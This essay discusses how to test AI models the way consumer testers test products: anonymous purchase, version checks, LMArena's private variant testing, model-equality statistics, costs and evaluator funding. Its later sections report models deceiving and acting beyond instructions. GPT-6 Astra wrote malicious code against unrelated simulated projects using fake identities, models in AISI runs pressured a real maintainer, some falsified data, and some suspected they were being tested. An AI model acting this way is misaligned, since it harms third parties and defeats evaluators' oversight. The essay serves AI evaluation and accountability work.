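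Stars may also be getting less informative. ZEW's *More High-Star Ratings in Product Reviews* describes a study of more than five million online reviews that the German research institute carried out with Stanford University. Star ratings rose over the years without any sign in the review texts that the products had improved. If most products have between four and five stars, small differences decide their ranking.

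Even so, shoppers tend to trust other customers over testers. Richard Essig, who studied the question for a doctorate at Virginia Tech, says in *The Customer's Always Right* that most people side with customers when the two disagree, because they assume customers are more like themselves. If a product has 2.5 stars beside its price, a tester's good grade may therefore raise sales by less than the wine studies suggest, since the Californian shelves displayed no customer ratings.

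### Whether bad results lead to better products

Ratings affect what people buy, as shown by randomly chosen labels, an accidental false rating and years of sales data. The evidence that ratings make manufacturers improve their products is mostly individual cases. Hilger and colleagues thought low-quality producers might improve to compete, but left the question to later research.

In the two best-documented cases, Consumer Reports measured the product before and after a change. Tesla shortened the Model 3's stopping distance by 19 feet, and Apple fixed the browser bug that had drained its laptops' batteries. The timing and the companies' own statements leave little doubt that the bad results prompted the changes. But both were software fixes, which cost far less than retooling a factory, so they provide little evidence of how often a manufacturer redesigns a washing machine after a bad rating.

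Other evidence is less direct. BDI advises companies to have staff ready on publication day to deal with their own production teams and suppliers. This shows that German industry expects a test to have consequences inside the factory, but not that any product changed. Consumer Reports says some companies use its tests in their quality checks, but this is a tester's claim about its own influence.

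As a rough example, if a product brings in €10 million a year and a bad grade cuts that by 15% to 27%, as the retailers reported in 1984, the manufacturer loses €1.5 million to €2.7 million in annual sales, or €450,000 to €810,000 in profit at a 30% margin. A €1 million redesign that won back all the lost sales would pay for itself in 15 to 27 months. That would make sense for a washing machine with five years left on the market, but not for a phone that the company will replace next autumn.

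Better scores after a bad grade would not prove that the rating improved the product. A product can do badly partly because the tester bought a poor unit, and the next unit will then probably do better even if the manufacturer has changed nothing. A manufacturer can also raise the score without improving the product, as happened when Samsung's televisions recognised the standard test patterns.

Comparing products on either side of a grade boundary offers a way around the first problem. Stiftung Warentest calls a 2.5 "good" and a 2.6 "satisfactory", although products with those grades are almost identical. If products that just missed "good" improved more by the next test than those that just reached it, the label would be the likely cause, because chance would affect both groups about equally. Testers already have the unrounded grades and repeat tests this study would need.

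## Testing AI models through ordinary paid access

Organisations that publish ratings of AI models have to decide where to get their samples, just as consumer testers do. An AI model here means a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes an answer to a written request. Most developers keep the program on their own computers and sell API access, which lets a customer's software send requests over the internet and receive the answers. They charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes (output) than for tokens the customer sends (input).

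The customer also needs to know which model version is answering. A version is one fixed state of a model, and its name often includes a date, as with OpenAI's gpt-4o-0513 and gpt-4o-0806, from May and August 2024. A seller may also offer a general name and switch it to a newer version at any time. An evaluator that reports only the general name doesn't tell readers which version it tested, an omission comparable to leaving the operating system out of a laptop review.

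### How evaluators get a model

AI evaluators can pay for an ordinary account like any programmer, but many also accept help from the models' developers. A developer may give an evaluator access before launch, so that scores are ready on launch day, or free credits for testing. The forum user ofirpress wrote that developers usually agree to free credits only once a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, has become popular. Another user asked whether the developer can then identify the test requests and handle them with extra care.

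A developer that gives an evaluator free credits knows who is testing its model, because the credits belong to a named account. Early access is riskier because the developer also chooses which model answers the requests, much as a carmaker chooses which car to lend a journalist. If ofirpress is right, free credits go to the popular benchmarks, whose scores developers have the most reason to influence.

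### The Llama 4 variant on LMArena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. A Meta vice-president wrote in the launch announcement that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. Visitors to this website (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena) type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

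People could not download the experimental version. The Decoder (2025) reported that LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which it wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Meta did not clearly break a rule. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena did not expressly forbid customised models at the time, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta did not tell readers that the score belonged to a different model from the free one. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that "results were fudged a little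 bit". LeCun was leaving to start his own company and criticised Meta on several other points in the same interview, but his account fits what LMArena found.

An evaluator that had downloaded Llama 4, or bought access from a company that hosted it, would have tested the publicly available version even if it suspected no one of wrongdoing.

### Choosing the best of 27

Meta had also tried out many other versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million LMArena contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. It counted 27 unnamed variants that Meta tested on the site in March 2025, shortly before the Llama 4 release, or 43 if you include LMArena's separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested ten variants between January and March. Developers could see the private scores and did not have to publish them.

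This favours developers that test many variants, because every score contains some luck, and the best of many scores probably contains a lot. Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which has its own models on LMArena. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes many of their claims. LMArena said that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

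Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree most about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. These figures can't both be right, since trying more variants cannot lower the expected best score. LMArena objected that the size of the gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

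The identical pair allows a rough check. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error of each score is about 10.7, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. The best of 27 equal models should score about two standard errors above the average, a gain of roughly 21 points from luck alone. That is twice LMArena's figure and well below the simulated ones. The gain would also shrink as new votes came in, falling by half if a model won its place with 2,000 votes and received 2,000 more after its release.

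However, this estimate covers only luck. Real variants also differ, and a developer can pick the one that voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, and it is one if the developer then sells that variant and voters like the same things as customers. With Llama 4, Meta released a different model from the one it had entered, and the emoticons suggest that it had tuned its entry for voters.

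LMArena has since tightened its rules. Its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), from September of that year, did not require a model tested before release to match the one on sale. By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required developers that wanted a launch-day score to confirm in writing that the two were identical. Arena removes the model from the ranking if they differ. Developers may still test several variants privately, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. A written promise makes it harder for a developer to explain a difference as a misunderstanding, but someone still has to compare the two models.

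### Whether Artificial Analysis buys anonymously

Artificial Analysis publishes comparisons of AI models and of the services that sell them. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, it uses a mixture of anonymous accounts, accounts with credits, and access keys that sellers provide specifically for benchmarking. If the main account is not anonymous, the company registers a separate anonymous one to check that the seller is not manipulating the results.

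That methodology covers speed tests. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview, Micah Hill-Smith, one of the founders, described a wider "mystery shopper policy". The company registers accounts that do not use its own internet domain and tests both speed and ability through them. Hill-Smith said that a private connection from a developer might not lead to the model the public gets, and that no developer had objected to the policy because each wants to be sure its competitors are not cheating.

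Sellers must also accept integrity terms that forbid them to identify the company's traffic and give it special treatment, such as reserved hardware or a different model. If the company suspects a breach, it may remove the seller from its rankings and say so publicly.

All this comes from Artificial Analysis itself, and its methodology does not report how often results from the anonymous and known accounts have differed. Publishing that figure would let readers judge how well the check works. Stiftung Warentest publishes a similar figure when it reports how many licensed products it retested. Artificial Analysis also sells private benchmarking to AI companies, although nobody pays to appear in its public rankings.

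### A purchase procedure

An evaluator could copy the consumer testers more closely by making the anonymous purchase its main test instead of a check on another one.

The evaluator's shoppers would open accounts in their own names, pay the listed price by card and be reimbursed, much as Consumer Reports' secret shoppers are. This works even if the seller asks for proof of identity, as long as the shopper's name is not publicly linked to the evaluator. The shoppers also need to disguise their traffic. Artificial Analysis' terms mention several ways a seller could recognise a tester, including internet addresses, the content of requests and patterns of traffic. Someone who sends all 500 questions of a famous benchmark in their original order within an hour is easy to spot, so the shoppers should shuffle the questions and spread them over several accounts and days, with ordinary requests in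 between.

Evaluators should ask for a dated version of a model and record its exact name. They should also record the settings, because a model allowed to think for longer usually does better.

An evaluator needs to test on several dates because a seller can change its service, and to buy from several sellers because the same model can perform differently depending on who runs it. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured these differences for models that developers publish for anyone to run. It ran each model itself as a reference, then gave the same tests to companies that sell access to it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 37% in the reference run on a test of using software tools correctly, but only 22% through some sellers, so an evaluator that bought from only one seller might have blamed the model for the seller's faults. Some sellers of GLM-5.2 cut answers off before the model had finished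 reasoning, and the strictest of them scored half the reference result or less on science questions. Most sellers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

Each task needs several runs, since a model usually chooses its words partly at random and may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. The evaluator should also keep every request and answer, with its date, seller, version and settings. If a developer disputes the score, the evaluator can then find out whether the test went wrong, which Stiftung Warentest failed to do with the Pyrexx smoke detector.

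### Checking whether two services run the same model

A shopper can read the model number on a dishwasher, but an API customer has to trust the seller about which model is answering. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a statistical check of this using only the answers.

Because answers vary at random, two different replies to the same request prove nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore sent 25 requests to each service and collected about ten answers to each request, or 250 answers per service. For each pair of answers to the same request, they counted the positions at which both had the same token or character. If both services run the same model, an answer from service A should match answers from service B about as often as it matches other answers from A. The test computes

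*D* = (average match within A) + (average match within B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

and *D* should be close to zero if the services are the same. If answers match in 12 places on average within A, 11 within B and only 9 between them, *D* is 12 + 11 − 18 = 5. To find out whether chance could produce such a value, a computer can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate *D* each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the test concludes that the services differ.

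Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. These included quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run, and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text. In the median case the test detected the change 77.4% of the time, though it did much worse with the mildest form of quantisation. It detected every substitution of a completely different model. It was less reliable with closely related models, and distinguished two versions of Meta's Llama in only about 75% of attempts.

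They then audited 31 services from nine sellers that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and the test flagged 11. The test was set to flag a faithful service at most 1% of the time, so they could expect at most about 0.3 false alarms. Every Perplexity service failed. Some services differed from the original model about as much as a completely different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang had co-founded Together AI, one of the sellers that passed. According to the paper, no seller saw the results before publication.

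The flagged services were not necessarily worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. The test can show that a seller changed something, but the evaluator still has to run its normal tasks to find out whether the change matters to users.

Gao and colleagues could do this audit because Meta publishes Llama's weights, so they could run the original model themselves. That isn't possible with private models such as Claude or the current GPT models, but an evaluator can still compare sets of answers from the developer's own service. It could save the answers it got through early access, ask the same questions through an anonymous account after launch, and run the test on the two sets. That would check the promise Arena now collects in writing. An evaluator can also compare today's answers with last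 month's, or the answers a known account gets with those an anonymous account gets.

The test can also expose companies that sell a private model without the developer's permission. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to three unofficial resellers. One claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, but its answers to mathematics and science questions differed from the official ones for both models. The paper warns that a pass does not certify a seller, because the test covers only the requests the evaluator sent. Repeating the test reduces the risk of missing a change. If each attempt catches a change 77.4% of the time, three independent attempts would all miss it only about 1% of the time (0.226³).

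### What an AI seller can do that a shop cannot

Once a tester has bought a vacuum cleaner, the manufacturer no longer controls it, apart from any software updates. An AI developer runs its product on its own computers throughout the test, so it can change the product between requests and treat each customer differently. Anonymous buying stops a seller from favouring an evaluator it cannot identify, but it does not give the evaluator a copy to keep. A test of a private model may be impossible to repeat in five years because the developer may have withdrawn the model.

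The seller also sees every question. A consumer tester can reuse its test fires for years, but an evaluator's secret questions have passed through the seller's computers after one test, and a developer that trained its next model on them would raise the score without making the model more useful. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model trained without LMArena conversations won 23.5% of comparisons on a benchmark that imitates LMArena, and 49.9% when such conversations made up 70% of its training data. LMArena pointed out that this benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to its own ranking. It still applies to the many other evaluators that use fixed questions.

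A seller's contract may promise not to train on customers' requests, but the customer cannot check this. An evaluator can look for signs of such training by mixing old questions with new ones. If a model gets 70% of 250 old questions right and 60% of 250 new ones, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The new questions might be harder, so the evaluator would also need to check whether models that never received the old ones show the same gap.

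Sometimes the model a customer asked for does not answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs automatic safety checks on requests to its stronger models. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, an API customer whose request fails the check gets a normal response marked as a refusal, and can usually get an answer by sending the request to another Claude model. In Anthropic's own app, some higher-risk requests to Opus 5 or 5.5 automatically go to a less capable model. The checks also sometimes stop harmless technical work, as Anthropic acknowledged for its Fable 5 model.

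This changes what a score means. Suppose the checks refuse 40 of 500 tasks, and the model solves 70% of the other 460, or 322. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, the score is 64.4%, which is what a customer gets from the first model alone. If it passes the 40 refused tasks to a weaker model that solves half of them, the score is 68.4%, which is what a customer gets from the two models together. An evaluator should publish both scores, which it can do only if its logs show which model wrote each answer. Inspect, a free testing program from the UK government's AI Security Institute, records this, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

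Anonymity can affect the result. Anthropic says it is working on safety checks that use "account trust signals", so a new customer might get more refusals than a long-standing one asking the same question. An anonymous evaluator would then be measuring what new customers get, which is fair as long as it says so. Repeating the tests on an account the evaluator has used for months would show how much account history matters.

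Unlike most people who buy a kettle, an API customer also accepts a contract. Some database companies have long used their licences to forbid customers to publish speed tests without permission, and an AI seller could do the same. Even without such a clause, it can close the account of a customer who appears to be probing for dangerous answers. That can stop a test before it is finished, whereas Suzuki had to sue for years over one that had already been published. An evaluator should therefore have a lawyer read the terms before it buys access. It could also refuse to rate a model whose seller forbids testing and tell readers why, since a blank row in the ratings table would embarrass the seller.

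### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may recognise a test without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test. Models learn from text that includes exam questions, published benchmarks and articles about how people test AI. Some models have written in their reasoning that a request looked like a test.

How much it matters that a model can recognise a test depends on what the evaluator is measuring. A model that recognises a mathematics problem as a test question still has to solve it, unless it has seen the answer in training. Good behaviour is easier to fake, so a model that suspects it is being tested on whether it will lie to a customer or help with fraud may behave better than it otherwise would. Scores for honesty and safety therefore need more caution than scores for ability. A model could also do badly on purpose,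 though an ordinary buyer has less reason to worry about that.

The evaluator can write the same request in two forms, one like an exam question and the other like a hurried customer's message, with typing errors and irrelevant details. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of 400 exam-style requests and 6% of 400 natural ones. That gap is nearly three standard errors, which would be good evidence that the model behaves differently when a request looks like a test. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence that it treats both alike, because it may have recognised both forms as tests.

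Television testers can vary the size of the test window, and Artificial Analysis similarly varies the prompts in its speed tests. It draws new prompts for each run from a large collection and sends the same ones to every service, so the results stay comparable. But developers can still improve at a known type of task. Hill-Smith said that models had become exceptionally good at competition mathematics without improving as much at the work people want from them. He saw no remedy except to keep building new tests.

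### What a test costs

Most organisations can afford to pay the normal price. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose an evaluator runs 500 tasks five times each, using 20,000 input and 40,000 output tokens per run. The 2,500 runs would use 50 million input tokens, costing $200, and 100 million output tokens, costing $2,000, for a total of $2,200. The table shows what other test plans would cost at the same prices.

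| Plan | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model, each task once | 500 | $440 |
| One model, each task five times | 2,500 | $2,200 |
| One model, five times on each of three dates | 7,500 | $6,600 |
| 20 models, each task five times | 50,000 | $44,000 |

Comparing 20 models would therefore cost about as much as one of Consumer Reports' test cars, though writing good tasks and checking the answers would add staff costs.

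The repeated runs make close comparisons possible. Suppose two equally good models each have either a 10% or a 90% chance of solving any given task. With one run per task, their scores would differ by no more than 3.7 points in 95% of tests. With five runs, that limit falls to 1.7 points. Artificial Analysis repeats its tests until its main index is accurate to within about one point. Its founders said this is one reason their costs have risen so much from the initial total of hundreds of dollars.

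Tasks with many steps can cost far more, because the software usually sends the whole conversation again at each step. If a model takes 40 steps, starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step, it reads 1.58 million input tokens per run, compared with 20,000 for a single step. The input for 2,500 runs would then cost $15,800 instead of $200. Sellers usually charge much less for text stored from the previous step. If stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, the input bill falls to about $2,100. An evaluator should therefore run a few tasks before setting a budget.

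As with phones that receive updates, a cheap monthly check can show when a full retest is needed. Repeating the $2,200 test every month would cost $26,400 a year, while the check by Gao and colleagues costs about a dollar per run. With the threshold at 1%, a monthly check would wrongly flag an unchanged service about once in eight years, but it would miss more small changes.

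## AI versions that are not on sale, and who would pay for independent tests

An evaluator that buys API access anonymously learns what other customers will get. It cannot buy access to an unreleased model, a version with the safety filters switched off, or a private model's internal calculations or training records. For these it needs the developer's permission, and consumer testers have spent decades avoiding that kind of dependence.

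### What OpenAI held back from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" on its own scale for hacking ability. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write attacks that exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a small group of testers would get the advanced security functions first, and more defenders would get them later through its Daybreak Blue programme.

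Ordinary customers get a version that refuses most harmful requests, and extra filters called classifiers look for dangerous ones. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests worded to get round the company's rules on hacking, so a customer who tested its hacking ability would mostly be measuring refusals.

Developers can switch off such filters for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) because they treat it as a "trusted testing partner", as AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it. AISI tested Astra before release, without the cyber classifiers, on difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet. Astra sometimes attacked simulated software projects that had nothing to do with the exercise, writing malicious code for them and inventing identities to deceive their developers.

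Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's own test had ranked the two models the other way round. OpenAI placed a tempting target beside a hacking task, and GPT-5.6 Sol pursued it in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Both results can be true, because the tests tempted the models in different ways. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's test would have concluded that Astra was the safer model in this respect.

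The wording of the instructions also mattered. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published at launch, gives AISI's result as 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 in 500. AISI published its own account, which gives the 29.2% figure, on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. The 12% and 29.2% figures may count different sets of runs, but customers who relied on OpenAI's document before then would have thought the behaviour less than half as common as AISI later reported.

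Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's written reasoning on two of those days. In one exercise Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at one high setting Astra wrote in 41.1% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, because Astra was so often suspicious and the testing time was so short, the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

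### The risks of testing without filters

Testing an AI model without filters can do harm outside the laboratory, unlike testing a mower that catches fire. On 28 July 2026 AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking exercise with open internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, models had acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that it had no system for monitoring the runs in real time.

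A consumer tester that wanted such versions would need secure computers and constant monitoring, but the runs can be cheap. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, also without safeguards, had broken into a simulated company network that AISI had expected to resist attack for much longer. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run cost $168, so the 12 runs cost roughly $2,000, about the price of a repeated test of one model through ordinary access.

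AISI also published that test's weaknesses. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

### How much access a question needs

Evaluators call ordinary access "black-box" because they see only the requests and the answers. With white-box access they can also inspect the model's internal calculations and retrain it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the general case for giving auditors more than black-box access. One of their reasons is that black-box methods are unreliable at finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. An evaluator who does not know the phrase could send a million requests without using it.

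Rare answers cause a similar problem. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question 0.5% of the time, an evaluator who asks it 200 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer (0.995²⁰⁰). About 600 attempts would bring the chance down to 5%. Some developers can show the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. With these, one request would be enough if the dangerous answer is a single token, such as "yes".

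*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs and leaves open when an auditor needs more. It argues that this access gives direct evidence about the specific system, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and produces results that are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That guarantee is too strong if a model acts differently when it suspects a test, and Astra's outputs often expressed that suspicion.

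Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose matching evaluators' access to the risk. They think black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while a sudden jump in ability might justify white-box access. They accept that deeper access could leak trade secrets and take up the developer's staff time, but expect safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised document rooms, to reduce these problems. Casper co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 one, so the agreement between them is not independent support.

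The table applies the same idea to the questions a rating organisation might ask.

| Question | What the evaluator needs | Can a customer buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which model gives the best answers for its price? | Ordinary access | Yes |
| Does the product give dangerous everyday advice? | Ordinary access | Yes |
| Can users get round the safety filters? | Ordinary access, and a contract that allows the attempt | Sometimes |
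| How well could the model hack without filters? | A version without filters | No |
| Is the model safe enough to release? | The same, weeks before launch | No |
| Does the model have a hidden behaviour? | Internals, and preferably training records | Only in part, and only if the developer publishes the model |

Models with published weights are the exception, because an evaluator can inspect their internals without asking. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart could test the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model of this type, without a special version from its developer. Developers usually still keep the training records private.

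### Chatbots in the consumer magazines

Consumer testers have begun with the questions in the first two rows. In a test published in November 2025, Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools. Its experts rated each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Overall scores ranged from 55% to 71%, with Perplexity highest. One question included a deliberate mistake, asking how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an Isa, a tax-free British savings account, when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not point out the mistake.

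In a separate test with 15 money questions, Which? got a different order:

| Tool | Accuracy | Ethical responsibility | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 66% | 60% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 61% | 60% | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 58% | 54% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 58% | 47% | 60% |

Perplexity, which won the larger test, finished joint last. The overall scores match a plain average of the five ratings, so accuracy counts for only 20%. That looks low for financial advice, but raising it to 60% doesn't change the order.

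The number of questions matters more than the weights. If scores for individual answers typically vary by about 20 points, the standard error of the gap between two tools is about 7 points with 15 questions and 4.5 with 40. The 8-point gap between Gemini and Perplexity could easily be due to chance, but the 16-point gap in the larger test probably is not. The actual standard errors would be somewhat smaller because every tool answered the same questions.

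In 2024, Consumer Reports compared five chatbots' health and safety advice with that of its own experts and found some of the chatbots' advice inaccurate and potentially dangerous, according to KSAT's *Should you ask AI health questions?* (2024). One question was how many carbon monoxide detectors a home needs. This method works well when experts agree on the answer, as they do about detectors. Stiftung Warentest's comparison of five chatbots on medical symptoms also needed agreed answers.

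Consumer Reports has also examined safeguards that any customer can try out. It assessed six products that copy a person's voice and found that four did not take basic steps to stop users from cloning a voice without permission, according to Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*

In the most extensive of these tests, a Swiss university of applied sciences gave ten chatbots 331 everyday, professional and creative tasks for the television programme Kassensturz. If answers varied by the same amount, that many tasks would cut the standard error of a gap to about 1.6 points.

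### Scores at a launch

Microsoft (2025) announced in a press release that the university had rated its Copilot chatbot "Good" overall in the Swiss test. A shopper cannot tell from that word whether rival chatbots did better. Unlike a licensed test mark, a press release does not expire, even though Copilot changes with each update.

Developers also quote scores for versions that most customers cannot use. OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. In a note, OpenAI said the results reflected Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration". OpenAI was more open about this than Meta was about Llama 4, but customers would have learned more if the table had also included the ordinary version's score. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen the ExploitBench answers in training, so it built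 another test from 20 more recent flaws. Outsiders cannot easily repeat this internal test.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The version that customers could buy the following April solved about 10% when the research organisation Epoch AI tested it. Customers could not buy the performance OpenAI had announced, but the drop does not prove that anyone misreported a result, because OpenAI had used more computing power and the two tests used different selections of problems.

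OpenAI does correct its documents. On 22 September it revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the test wrongly, and it noted the change at the top of the system card. News articles from launch day will mostly still have the old figures.

### Terms that protect an invited evaluator

An evaluator that accepts special access can no longer be anonymous, so its independence depends on what it agrees with the developer beforehand.

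The most important term in the agreement is the evaluator's right to publish without the developer's approval. A developer can reasonably ask an evaluator to remove details that would help an attacker, and Charnock and colleagues suggest cutting sensitive information that is not central to the result. The agreement should set a short deadline for these requests and leave the final decision to someone other than the developer. AISI's separate account of Astra shows why independent publication matters. Its comparison with the older models put the developer's own ranking in doubt.

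The agreement also has to set the time and type of access before anyone sees a result. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo had three days with Astra, and Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When time is that short, an evaluator should at least publish how long it had and which version it tested.

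Evaluators also need the right to check a developer's repair of any fault they find. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that in April 2026 AISI found a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but Transformer argued that the public still could not know whether the safeguards were good enough. Much like OpenAI, the smoke-detector laboratory had vouched for its own results.

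In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. They could see things that visitors have to take on trust. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, once had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which an embedded evaluator could look at. But people who share an office with the staff may become reluctant to embarrass them, and the company could end the arrangement after a bad report. The pledge would be stronger if an outside body paid the evaluators and the company had to explain publicly why it removed an evaluator.

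### Where AI evaluators get their money

METR comes closest to refusing payments from manufacturers, as the consumer testers do. It has said that it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and free computing credits. It still depends on developers for access.

OpenAI paid for the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, and could see most of them with their solutions. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3's score, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI's access to the questions threatened the test more than its money did, because a developer that has seen the questions can still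 change its model to score better. Epoch withheld some of the problems from OpenAI to guard against this.

LMArena began as a university project at Berkeley and became a company. It raised $100 million in May 2025 in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. Andreessen Horowitz also holds stakes in AI developers, including OpenAI, whose models LMArena ranks. LMArena has since begun selling evaluations to companies, as Artificial Analysis does. Firms with an interest in either company's rankings may also be large customers of it. Which?'s referral fees create a similar risk. Readers could judge the risk if both companies published the share of their income that comes from their largest customer.

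### Whether others could pay instead

Readers could afford the tests that need only ordinary access. An evaluator that employed ten people at $150,000 each and spent $44,000 a month comparing 20 models would need about $2 million a year, which 34,000 subscribers paying $60 each would cover. The same work would cost Which? about $4 a year per member. Persuading people to pay would be harder, because LMArena and Artificial Analysis publish free rankings. Businesses may be better customers than households, because a firm that spends $1 million a year on API access would save $30,000 if choosing a better model cut its bill by 3%.

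Subscribers are unlikely to pay for tests of hacking or weapons-related abilities, because the results protect non-subscribers just as much and the evaluator may have to withhold the most alarming details. These tests need funding from donors or taxpayers.

Donors already support METR. A foundation has no financial interest in which company's model does best unless it owns shares in one, but it may still prefer certain conclusions. A donor who believes that AI is very dangerous may prefer alarming results, and one who expects great benefits may prefer reassuring ones. An evaluator with several donors of different views could publish results that disappoint any one of them and still have funding from the others.

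AISI receives state money, and it paid Epoch AI for a 2024 study of researchers' views on automating AI research. It has reason not to offend Anthropic and OpenAI, because governments want to attract AI companies and its work with both developers is voluntary. It still reported that Astra attacked simulated software more often than its predecessors, which is good evidence that it will publish findings that embarrass a developer that gives it access.

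An endowment like Stiftung Warentest's would protect an evaluator from a change of government or a displeased donor. At the foundation's 2023 return of 3.8%, a fund of about $130 million would produce $5 million a year. A government could raise the $130 million through a levy on developers in proportion to their revenue. Developers would then pay for the tests, but none could reduce its bill by getting a good result or by withdrawing after a bad one. The evaluator would still need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, unless the law required developers to give access.
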